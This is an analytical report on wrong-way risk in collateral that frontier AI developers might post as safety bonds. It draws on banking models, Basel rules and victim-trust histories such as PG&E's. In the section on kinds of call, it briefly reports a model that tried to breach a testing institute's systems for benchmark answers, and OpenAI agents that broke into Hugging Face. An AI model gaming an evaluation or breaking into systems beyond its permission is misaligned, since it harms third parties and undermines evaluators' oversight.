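# Wrong-way risk in collateral posted by frontier AI firms

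## What is wrong-way risk, and why does it matter for AI firms?

In banking, wrong-way risk is the risk that collateral loses value, or a debt grows, as the other party becomes more likely to fail. The simplest case is a loan against the borrower's own shares. Suppose a bank lends a company $100 million and takes $150 million of the company's shares as collateral, which the bank may sell if the company does not repay. The bank looks safe at first because the shares are worth 50% more than the debt. If the company goes bankrupt, the bank needs to sell the shares, but they are now worth almost nothing because shareholders are paid only after everyone the company owes money to.

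Wrong-way risk matters for AI because some people want frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models, to post safety bonds. A safety bond is collateral that a developer would forfeit for breaking a safety commitment, or that would pay for harm it caused. The assets that developers have in abundance (their own shares, stakes in other AI companies, AI chips) are valuable mostly because investors expect the AI industry to do well. A disaster or a market crash could therefore reduce the value of a bond made of these assets just when it falls due.

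### Specific, general and right-way

In this report, the beneficiary is the party entitled to the collateral, such as the bank in the case above, or a regulator or a victims' fund in the case of a safety bond. The call is the moment the beneficiary becomes entitled to take it. Because prices move, a careful beneficiary counts an asset at less than its market price, and the percentage it takes off is the haircut. With a haircut of one third, the $150 million of shares counts as $100 million.

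A partial haircut protects against an ordinary fall in price, but *Wrong way risk II*, a sponsored article on the trade site Risk.net, concludes that a borrower's own shares need a haircut of 100% in reverse repos, which are loans against securities that the lender holds until repayment. A diligent credit manager gives the shares no value and treats the loan as unsecured. The same applies to securities of a closely related company, such as a subsidiary, and bank capital rules are similar.

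The article also explains why banks needed the concept. An ordinary lender knows what the borrower owes, but the value of a trading desk's contracts moves with the market, so its loss from a counterparty's failure depends on the day of the failure. Banks commonly estimated that loss by averaging over many simulated markets, assuming that market prices were unrelated to whether the counterparty survived. Wrong-way risk is the part of the loss that this assumption misses.

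*Counterparty Risk FAQ* (Brigo, 2011) gives an example with no collateral, in which the debt itself grows. A bank agrees to an oil swap with an airline, under which the bank pays a fixed price and receives the market price. If the swap covers a million barrels at a fixed price of $80 and oil rises to $120, the airline owes the bank $40 million. The higher price also raises the airline's fuel bill and pushes it towards bankruptcy, so the bank is owed the most when the airline is least able to pay.

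If the airline instead pays the fixed price, the link works in the bank's favour, because the airline owes money when oil is cheap and its business is doing well. Collateral can also be right-way, meaning that it gains value in the circumstances in which the beneficiary calls it. Barrels of oil pledged by an airline would be an example. Cash is neither right-way nor wrong-way, since its face value is the same whatever happens to the airline.

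Article 291 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, archived in Britain as *Article 291 U.K. Wrong-Way Risk* (2013), defines two kinds of wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when the likelihood that counterparties default is "positively correlated with general market risk factors". Specific wrong-way risk arises when a bank's future exposure to one counterparty rises with that counterparty's probability of default "due to the nature of the transactions". Better Regulation's *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk* has the same wording in the version that applied until the end of 2024.

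The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A developer's own shares bring specific wrong-way risk, since their value depends directly on the developer that pledged them. Shares in a rival, or a warehouse of chips, bring mainly general wrong-way risk, because their price and the developer's survival both depend on the market for AI. Article 291 also requires banks to test for general wrong-way risk with stress scenarios, including severe shocks in which the usual relationships between risk factors have changed. This matters for AI assets because their short price history includes no AI disaster from which to estimate a correlation.

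### Why anyone would ask an AI developer for collateral

A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An opinion article that Common Dreams published in October 2026 calls this limited liability a privilege granted by the state, and argues that it is justified on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation covers the harm a firm can do to others. For a chemical plant, the law can make that premise roughly true with tools such as liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds.

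Without such tools a firm can become judgment-proof, meaning it owns too little to pay the damages a court could order. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this first among the distortions that lead firms to take too little care, since it caps what they can lose. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. The developer would therefore lose money by buying a $3 billion safeguard that removes the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

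That sum leaves out the value of a successful developer's shares, which far exceeds the money in its accounts. The owners would lose all of that value in a bankruptcy, so they have a stronger reason to be careful than the sum implies. But the lost value can't be used to compensate victims, so the choice of collateral matters more for compensation than for deterrence.

Anthropic's finances show how a company's value can far exceed the money it has available for claims. Investors are expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion when it sells shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, based on the same filing. Victims who won damages from a bankrupt developer would generally rank as unsecured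 creditors alongside suppliers with claims under those contracts, while a beneficiary with collateral would have first claim on a particular asset.

Collateral stops a developer from spending the posted assets or pledging them to somebody else. It also lets a regulator impose a loss for a broken promise when nobody has suffered damage and there is nothing to sue over. But it does not by itself make the developer richer. A developer with $100 billion that posts a $20 billion bond still has $100 billion in total. The bond would solve the problem of judgment-proofness only if it were large enough to make the developer raise new money.

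Insurance would be the usual alternative, but very little is available. A Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, describes a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The Munich Re policy would cover at most 0.1% of a $50 billion liability. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

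People who sell AI insurance have a reason to make the liabilities sound large, so the estimates deserve some skepticism. The shortage of insurance is easier to believe, because a buyer describes it too. Anthropic warns in its filing, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Ordinary business policies may not make up the shortage. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks under existing insurance are "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covers nor explicitly excludes them. This year Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

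Several writers prefer new insurance schemes to bonds. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned jointly by the developers.

The Common Dreams article raises a harder objection to both bonds and insurance. All such tools assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe. Collateral might still discourage a developer from risking one.

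### Three kinds of call

A beneficiary might call a safety bond in three different situations, and the same collateral can hold its value in one and lose it in another.

The first is a breach without harm, in which a broken commitment comes to light before it causes any damage. Suppose a developer promises to keep any model that tries to break out of a test environment away from customers until outside evaluators have cleared it. An auditor then discovers that the developer has been selling such a model for a month. Nobody has lost anything, but the regulator may take the bond. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives two real examples of this kind of model behaviour. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model tried to breach the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into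 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported loss was "fairly benign", mainly answers to a benchmark, but OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and a bond for this sort of breach depends heavily on somebody noticing it.

In a disaster, the developer's system causes large damage. For example, an attacker might use its agents to shut down a region's power grid for two weeks, causing $200 billion in losses. A victims' fund would then need the whole bond quickly, from a company facing mass lawsuits. Anthropic concedes in its filing that criminals could use its models for cyberattacks and to develop weapons, and that the models could get into other people's systems against a user's intentions. Nothing on that scale has happened. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that the incidents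 the leading laboratories had disclosed included no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths.

The third is a collapse, in which the developer goes bankrupt during a fall of the whole AI sector. Investors withdraw and the developer cannot pay for the computing power it has ordered, though none of its models has hurt anyone. A regulator may still need money to guard the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and to monitor the copies already in use. The bond would pay for that work.

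Real events could combine these. A disaster may bankrupt the developer and also frighten investors away from its competitors. Investors may pull back even without a disaster. On 14 September 2026, AI-related shares fell around the world after the heads of some of the largest companies called for slower development, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

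### The legal position in December 2026

No American law, bill or accord with a published summary appears to make a frontier developer post collateral for safety. The enacted laws are about disclosure. According to a late November 2026 survey by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has legislated on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary.

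Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have the government fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). One violation that lasted a full year would cost at most $365 million, roughly 0.3% of the money thezvi counted at Anthropic. Unlike a bond, which is posted beforehand, a fine has to be collected after the event, from a company that may by then have nothing left. Senate negotiators have discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, which Reuters considered unlikely to become law. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee that covers standards, testing and audits. Anthropic's own draft bill would let a federal judge halt a dangerous model at the Commerce Department's request.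 Neither summary includes a duty to post collateral or buy insurance.

The nearest thing to a financial requirement is a bill proposed by California State Senator Josh Becker. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that it would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety and submit to independent checks. Developers would spend this money themselves, so no regulator or victim could claim it as they could a bond. The Common Dreams article proposes making a federal licence conditional on "insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms", but it is an opinion piece and no legislator has introduced its proposal as a bill.

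Summaries can omit a minor clause, so the finding is more certain for the enacted laws, which specialists have reviewed repeatedly, than for draft bills. It covers only the United States, and the EU, Britain and China would need to be checked separately.

Washington has relied on liability instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories, while some industry officials were asking for a government backstop. The quoted phrase comes from the headline of Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Yet Eastland (2026), *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts unsure whether existing law would hold the developer responsible at all, or the customer who deployed the model.

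Proposals to settle that question differ sharply. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers strictly liable, without victims having to prove negligence, once a model kills 100 people or destroys $1 billion of property. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would instead excuse developers who had published their safety protocols and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Strict liability would give victims a stronger claim, but the institute's summary lists no requirement that developers hold assets to cover it. Under the Illinois bill, victims would often have no claim for collateral to secure.

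### Collateral for lenders is a different thing

AI companies, and the firms that build data centres for them, borrow against chips and buildings under ordinary commercial contracts. The collateral protects a lender who chose the risk, charges interest for it, and can lose at most roughly what it lent. The trigger for claiming the collateral is usually a missed payment. A safety bond would protect the public, which did not choose the risk and whose losses have no such limit.

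Lenders' experience is useful evidence about what chips and shares fetch in a forced sale. It is much weaker evidence about a breach without harm, where the developer may be in perfect financial health. The two kinds of collateral also draw on the same assets, so once a lender has first claim on a developer's chips, a victims' fund can get only what is left after the lender is repaid.

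## How much does it take off the value of a pledge?

The cost of wrong-way risk depends on how far the collateral has fallen by the time of the call. The recoverable value R, meaning what the beneficiary gets after the fall in price and the cost of selling, is

R = V × (1 − d) × (1 − s)

Here V is the value of the asset when the developer posts it, d is the fractional fall in its price if the beneficiary calls the collateral, and s is the discount the beneficiary accepts to sell quickly. Suppose a developer's shares have fallen 70% when a regulator calls the bond, and the regulator has to sell them at 20% below the market price. Each dollar of shares posted brings in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 cents, so the developer would have to post $41.7 billion of shares to provide $10 billion of cover.

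Setting d to the fall in an ordinary bad year would be a mistake. If the regulator had assumed a 20% fall, it would have asked for only $15.6 billion of shares and recovered $3.75 billion.

### Why the average misleads

A beneficiary could also misjudge a pledge's value by averaging over all the ways a call might happen. In the following example, a developer posts $10 billion of its shares and a call then occurs. All figures are illustrative and ignore the cost of selling.

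| Kind of call | Chance, given a call | Money needed | Fall in share price | Value of the shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach without harm | 60% | $1bn | 10% | $9bn | $8bn to spare |
| Disaster | 10% | $10bn | 80% | $2bn | $8bn short |
| Collapse | 30% | $3bn | 60% | $4bn | $1bn to spare |

On average, the shares are worth $6.8 billion when the bond is called, almost three times the $2.5 billion the beneficiary needs. But in a disaster the bond leaves victims $8 billion short, and the surplus after a breach can't cover that shortfall because the two occur in different scenarios.

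The average gap, counting the other two cases as zero, is 10% of $8 billion, or $0.8 billion. If an analyst kept the same three needs and three price falls, with the same chances, but treated the needs as unrelated to the price falls, most disasters would happen while the shares were down only 10%, and the average gap would be $0.35 billion. In this example, the link between price and need more than doubles the average gap.

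Averages also give the wrong size for the bond. The average fall in the table is 32%, so a regulator that used it to secure $10 billion of cover would ask for $14.7 billion of shares, which would be worth $2.9 billion in a disaster. Full cover for the disaster would take $50 billion of shares, or $62.5 billion if the forced sale also cut the proceeds by 20%.

A bond meant to compensate victims has to be sized for the disaster itself, almost regardless of how likely the disaster is. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, the average gap would shrink to $80 million, but the victims of an actual disaster would still be $8 billion short. A bond meant only to punish a breach that causes no harm is much easier to size correctly, because the shares keep most of their value and the penalty can be modest.

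### Three links between the price and the call

Most directly, a disaster lowers the price of the pledged shares. If a developer's agents shut down a power grid, investors will expect lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps an order to withdraw the model, and they may sell within hours, leaving the beneficiary no time to ask for more collateral. The larger the damage, the more money victims need and the further the shares are likely to fall.

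A single outside cause can also both lower the collateral's value and trigger the call on it. For example, if interest rates rise sharply and investors stop financing AI, the developer's shares could drop and the developer could collapse. There is some evidence that economy-wide conditions affect safety too. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, compared accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines with fuel prices, stock market volatility, industrial production and Treasury bill rates, and found a strong association for most of them. If something similar is true of AI, and a regulator holds bonds from several developers, one shock could weaken all the bonds and make several calls more likely.

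The price can also fall first and help to cause the call. A developer that pays its bills by selling new shares runs short of money when its share price is low. It may then dismiss safety staff, shorten its tests or release a model early. This link is slower than the first, so a beneficiary might see the trouble coming. It is also the only one of the three that researchers have tested on many firms, though in other industries.

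### Do firms in financial trouble cut safety?

Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would give money to some firms at random and compare their accident rates with those of the rest. Researchers instead compare existing firms and study events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to accidents.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes in safety. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

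This estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the effect was larger and more precisely estimated. That counts against the explanation that good managers deliver both profits and safety.

The effect seems to come from the smaller airlines in her sample. She found no clear link between margins and accidents among the largest, and she suggests that they may have easier access to money or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. It is hard to tell which group a frontier developer resembles, because it is very large but depends on investors for cash, and no American regulator inspects it the way the FAA inspects airlines.

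Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so there is more data on them. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 companies for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (again one standard deviation), the injury rate at its sites the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. The injury rate was not linked to the company's debt a year later, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

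Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three sources of change in companies' cash. In 2004 a tax holiday let American companies bring home foreign profits cheaply. In 2007 and 2008 a credit freeze hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Over the whole period, swings in the oil price changed the money available to oil producers that also owned plants in other industries. In all three, more cash went with fewer injuries, and they estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would move the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%.

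The three tests are not equally good. In the credit-freeze test, the two groups of workplaces had different injury trends before the freeze, and the oil test covers only 19 oil-producing companies. Still, to explain the results, an unrelated cause would have had to produce the same pattern in three separate episodes.

Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Spending on AI safety is easy to cut for the same reasons, and its main benefits may go to outsiders who have no contract with the developer, whereas employers have to offer workers higher wages for dangerous jobs.

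Safety can also worsen in a boom, when the shares would be worth a lot. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that a rise in metal prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines, presumably because stopping work for safety costs more when each tonne is worth more. Shocks that only gave the mines more cash lowered injuries, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's result.

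BYU describes a study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, in which Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which profitability missed or beat the airline's goal, an accident became 7% less likely. This suggests that firms close to a target they badly want to hit are more worrying, and that a firm in deep trouble might become more careful.

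Collateral could even add to the problem. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after companies broke a loan condition and lenders gained more control over them, and attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. A regulator that demanded a large top-up from a struggling developer could create similar pressure by taking cash from it.

Together, the studies support a modest effect, probably strongest in firms that can't easily raise money. For the illustrative bond, if financial trouble raised the chance that a call is a disaster by 12%, from 10% to 11.2%, the average gap would grow from $0.8 billion to about $0.9 billion. The direct effect of a disaster on the share price matters far more, since the 80% fall creates the gap. This estimate could understate the danger from distress, because a developer on the edge of bankruptcy is in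 a worse position than a firm with one standard deviation less cash, and because none of these studies is about rare catastrophes caused by software.

### How banks model the link

Banks have a similar problem with the contracts they trade. They estimate a credit valuation adjustment, which is the amount to take off a contract's price for the chance that the other party fails while it owes the bank money. Vrins (2016), in *Wrong-Way Risk Models*, writes it for a counterparty that repays nothing as

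CVA = E[ V⁺(τ) × 1{τ ≤ T} ]

The counterparty fails at time τ and the contract ends at time T. V⁺(τ) is what the counterparty owes when it fails, or zero if it owes nothing. The last term is 1 if the counterparty fails before the contract ends and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all possible futures, in present-day money.

A bank that ignores wrong-way risk can multiply the average debt at each date by the chance that the counterparty fails on that date, then add up the results. To include the risk, the bank needs to use instead the average debt at each date given that the counterparty fails then. The safety bond needs its d for the same reason.

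Brigo and Vrins (2016), in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*, divide models of wrong-way risk into two families. Practitioners like the first, which uses a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. The bank simulates the value of its contracts separately, ranks the results from high to low, and correlates the ranking with the time of the counterparty's failure. If the correlation is strong, the counterparty tends to owe the bank more when it fails early. Academics prefer the second, in which the probability of failure varies over time with random shocks that are correlated with the market. Brigo and Vrins say that the copula method has no rigorous justification and can imply free profits that shouldn't exist, while the second method is sound but slow to compute and hard to use in practice.

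Vrins found that the same correlation has a much stronger effect in the copula model than in a model with a moving probability of failure. So even a bank that knew the correlation exactly could get quite different answers depending on which model it used.

Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, lets banks avoid some of this. A bank with an approved model estimates the average amount a counterparty is likely to owe over the next year and multiplies it by a factor called alpha, which roughly accounts for wrong-way risk and other things the average misses. The Basel Committee's *Annex 4* sets alpha at 1.4. A bank may use its own estimate if its supervisor agrees, but never one below 1.2.

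An alpha of 1.2 to 1.4 is much smaller than the effect in the illustrative bond, where the link multiplied the average gap by about 2.3. The two aren't quite comparable, because alpha applies to the average amount owed, and regulators chose it for banks with many counterparties, most of them only weakly linked to the value of their contracts. A bond that consists of one developer's own shares has no weakly linked counterparties to dilute the effect.

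Turlakov, who worked at the German bank WestLB, argues that correlations are the wrong tool for extreme events because they are unstable and describe the middle of a distribution better than its edges. In *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments* (2012) he adds the crisis to the calculation explicitly:

expected exposure = P × (exposure in the crisis) + (1 − P) × (ordinary exposure)

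P is the chance of the crisis given that the counterparty fails. Turlakov's main example is a ten-year swap in which the bank pays a fixed interest rate and receives a floating one, so the counterparty owes more when rates rise. The crisis is a default by the counterparty's government that raises interest rates by 5 percentage points. Including this crisis raises the adjustment from 0.078% to 0.127% a year, an increase of 63%. In this example the counterparty's failure is independent of the government's, so the whole increase comes from counting a crisis that the ordinary model left out. For counterparties whose fate depends more on the government's, Turlakov suggests setting P to 10 or 100 times the ordinary chance of the crisis, as long as P stays below one.

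This method suits a safety bond better than a correlation does, because the illustrative table is already a set of scenarios. But it needs the probability of an AI disaster, and no market of any depth prices that. Turlakov can take the chance of a government default from the market for default insurance, and he still calls calibrating such models for a large and varied portfolio "challenging if not nearly impossible".

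### A disaster with no precedent

Historical data is not much help either. Brigo points out that a firm fails only once, so a bank cannot observe the firm's own probability of failure and often uses the rate for firms with the same credit rating. There is no group of AI developers that have caused disasters from which a bank could estimate how often this happens or how far the share price falls on average.

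The four years without a disaster since ChatGPT's release tell us little about how likely one is. If disasters happen at random at a steady rate, four years without one rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three every four years. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, so the record can't show whether one disaster a decade or one in a thousand years is the better estimate.

The missing price data may matter more, since the size of the bond depends heavily on d, the fall in the share price. The share falls of autumn 2026 give some evidence of how far prices drop in a collapse, but they did not follow a disaster. With a 20% discount on a forced sale, $10 billion of cover requires $41.7 billion of shares if the price falls 70%, $62.5 billion if it falls 80% and $125 billion if it falls 90%. The discount would probably grow too, because $125 billion is an eighth of a company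 worth $1 trillion, and few buyers would want that much of a developer that had just caused a disaster.

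## What is a firm's own promise or share worth when it fails?

Bank regulators give a borrower's own shares no value as collateral. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, a chapter of the international standards on how much of its shareholders' money a bank must set against each loan, lets a bank set aside less if it holds good collateral. Securities issued by the borrower or a related company don't count, because they "provide little protection as collateral and are thus ineligible". The Committee reasons that collateral protects a bank only if the collateral's value isn't closely tied to the borrower's credit quality.

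A firm's shares can be good collateral when someone else pledges them. Banks may count cash, gold, government bonds above a minimum rating, and shares in a main stock index as collateral that reduces their capital requirements. So a bank that lends against Microsoft shares gets a reduction if the borrower is a pension fund, but not if it is Microsoft.

A large haircut would not be an adequate substitute for the ban. In the 2019 version of the chapter, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision bases haircuts on how far a price might move before the bank can sell, which it assumes takes 5 business days for some loans and 20 for others. That works for a government bond, whose price on the day of the default has little to do with the borrower, but not for the borrower's own shares.

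The National Bank Act of 1864 contained a related but much older American ban, which forbade national banks to lend against their own shares. If a bank lends a shareholder $1 million against $1 million of its own shares, the shareholder has in effect taken back the money that was supposed to absorb the bank's losses. If the bank then fails, its depositors are left with a loan secured by worthless shares. American nuclear regulators similarly bar the trusts that pay for dismantling reactors from investing in the reactor owner's securities.

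The Basel rule assumes that the beneficiary needs the collateral only when the other party can't pay. That is true when the developer collapses, but if it commits a breach that causes no harm, it is still healthy and its shares sell at nearly full price. A disaster is harder to classify, because the developer may survive it. A few companies that caused mass harm have paid their victims in shares or promises, and their records show what those payments were worth.

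### PG&E's payment in shares

PG&E, a California gas and electricity utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of wildfires. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, killed 85 people. The bankruptcy plan created a trust for the victims and promised it $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in shares of the reorganised company. More than 85% of the victims who voted approved the plan.

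When PG&E left bankruptcy on 1 July 2020, the shares it gave the Fire Victim Trust were worth $4.3 billion, 36% less than the promised $6.75 billion. According to the trust's *A Letter from the Trustee* (2022), a formula in the plan set the number of shares at about 478 million. They traded at about $9 each that day. A separate trust for the insurance companies that had already paid out on the fires received $11 billion, all in cash.

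The trust kept all its shares for a year and a half and then sold them in blocks over almost two years. The table draws on the trust's audited accounts, letters to victims and filings with the securities regulator.

| Date of sale | Shares sold | Proceeds | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and April 2022 | 100 million | $1.2bn | about $12 |
| October to December 2022 | 130 million | $1.9bn | about $14.70 |
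| January 2023 | 60 million | $0.92bn | $15.26 |
| April 2023 | 60 million | $0.97bn | $16.11 |
| July 2023 | 60 million | $1.05bn | $17.56 |
| December 2023 | 67.7 million | about $1.2bn | about $17.70 |
| Total | 477.7 million | about $7.2bn | about $15.20 |

The figures up to April 2023 come mainly from the accounts that the Fire Victim Trust (2023) filed with the bankruptcy court. The proceeds of the last sale, in December, are less certain because the Trust reported only that its "final stock sales" raised $1.2 billion. That figure probably covers the December sale alone, since dividing it by the 67.7 million shares sold that month gives a price close to July's.

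The trust therefore received about two thirds more than the shares were worth on delivery, and 7% more than the amount promised in the plan. But American consumer prices rose by about 15% between July 2020 and January 2023, which was roughly the midpoint of the sales, so after inflation the victims got slightly less than promised.

The fire victims also waited a long time for their money. The trust first paid 30% of each award, because its advisers didn't know how many claims would come in or how much the shares would sell for. After selling shares, it raised the rate to 45% in February 2022 and 60% in January 2023. The final rate is 71.25%, with the last payment due in October 2026 (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). The shares caused only part of the delay, since most claims did not arrive until late 2020 and early 2021, and the trust had to value each one individually.

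The trust did better by keeping the shares. If it had sold them all at $9 on the first day, it would have had about $2.9 billion less, and its final payment rate on the $19.57 billion it awarded would have been around 56% instead of 71%. The insurers' $11 billion covered 55% of the $20 billion they had paid or set aside. The victims ended up with a better rate than the insurers, but they had to take a risk that the insurers avoided.

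The PG&E shares were worth $5.95 billion at the end of 2020, according to the Fire Victim Trust (2021). By June 2022 the price had fallen back to $9.78 a share, and the trustee was asking the State of California for a loan so that he would not have to sell "into a down market". The trust's investment guidelines allow it to buy only instruments backed by the United States. Yanni (2023) explains in *Letter from the Trustee* that the trust keeps its cash in Treasury bills because they are free of risk and easy to sell when claims fall due. The trust held $4.3 billion of PG&E shares because the plan had delivered them, and would never have bought them under that policy.

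The shares also exposed the trust to a tax of more than 40% on any gain above $9 a share, until its lawyers obtained a ruling from the tax authority that saved over $100 million on the first sales alone. The trust also owned nearly a quarter of PG&E, whose fires had burned its beneficiaries' homes, so any safety order that cut PG&E's profits would have cut the victims' compensation. A regulator who held a developer's shares would have a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether to announce a breach.

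PG&E's bankruptcy makes shares look like better collateral for a safety bond than they are, mainly because the victims received their shares after the disaster, when the price had already fallen. PG&E's shares traded at nearly $48 just before the Camp Fire and under $10 when the company announced its bankruptcy two months later. Shares pledged as a bond in October 2018 would have lost about 80% of their value by the time victims needed them. The later recovery from $9 to $17 would have made up only a small part of that loss.

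PG&E's recovery may not carry over to AI firms either. PG&E is a regulated monopoly, and Californians went on needing electricity whatever they thought of the company, whereas an AI developer's customers can move to a competitor within days. PG&E's shareholders also kept their shares, but many bankruptcies cancel existing shares.

### Manville's shares and Mallinckrodt's promise

Johns Manville, an American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits it expected. The trust that took over the claims in 1988 received insurance money, Manville bonds that would pay out over many years, and half of the company's ordinary shares, with a right to raise its stake to 80%. It began by paying claims in full and ran short of cash within about two years. Its stake was still valuable, but the trust could not turn a controlling interest into cash quickly enough to pay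 claimants.

After a court-supervised reorganisation, the Manville trust paid 10% of the value of each claim from 1995 and 5% from 2001. These rates were low mainly because there were far more claims than originally forecast, not because of the shares. The trust sold its stake for well over $1 billion when Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001. Like PG&E, Manville kept running a business that people needed, and its shares recovered once the bankruptcy had capped what it owed. But the recovery took more than a decade, and many people with asbestos-related cancer die within two years of diagnosis.

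When Mallinckrodt, a manufacturer of opioid painkillers, left its first bankruptcy in June 2022, it promised to pay $1.725 billion over eight years to trusts for people and governments harmed by opioids. It filed for bankruptcy again in August 2023, and the second plan cancelled about $1 billion of the payments. The trusts had received about $700 million by then, or 41% of the promised total. They had no collateral, so they ranked behind the lenders who did.

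Mallinckrodt failed mainly because its debts were too large for its sales, not because of any new disaster. A safety bond that was only a developer's promise to pay could also fail for ordinary commercial reasons, years after the harm.

### Coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up

American coal companies must restore the land they have mined, and must normally post cash, bonds or other securities to cover the cost. Some states have let large companies rely on their own finances instead, which is called self-bonding. Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest coal companies in the country, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, all went bankrupt. *Financial Assurances for Reclamation*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, was a response to these bankruptcies.

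Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016) puts the three companies' self-bonds at $2.2 billion when they filed for bankruptcy. *Now is the time to end self-bonding*, by the campaign group WORC, gives $2.3 billion. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counts $2.4 billion for all coal companies then in bankruptcy, out of $3.86 billion nationwide. Insurance Journal's earlier *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives $3.6 billion for the three, but that figure is close to the national total and was probably confused with it.

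A self-bond is riskier than it looks because mining companies stop mining when coal is unprofitable, which is also when they can't afford the clean-up. All three companies were in trouble at once because Chinese demand had fallen and natural gas had become cheap. An AI collapse could likewise leave several developers short of cash at the same time.

Wyoming's regulators first settled for $75 million against Arch's self-bonds of more than $450 million, in a deal a federal judge approved in February 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Coal Mine Companies Should Cover Full Cleanup* (2016). A similar deal with Alpha set aside $61 million against $411 million. If the companies had then shut down without cleaning up the land, the regulators would have recovered about 17% and 15% of the bonded amounts.

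Neither company shut down. Alpha agreed in July 2016 to replace its Wyoming self-bonds with other guarantees as part of its exit from bankruptcy, and Arch agreed to phase out its own. So the 15% and 17% are better evidence of what regulators could secure during bankruptcy than of what taxpayers finally lost. The regulators presumably had some leverage because the companies wanted to keep mining. An AI regulator would have comparable leverage over a developer that wanted to keep selling its models, but not over one closing for good.

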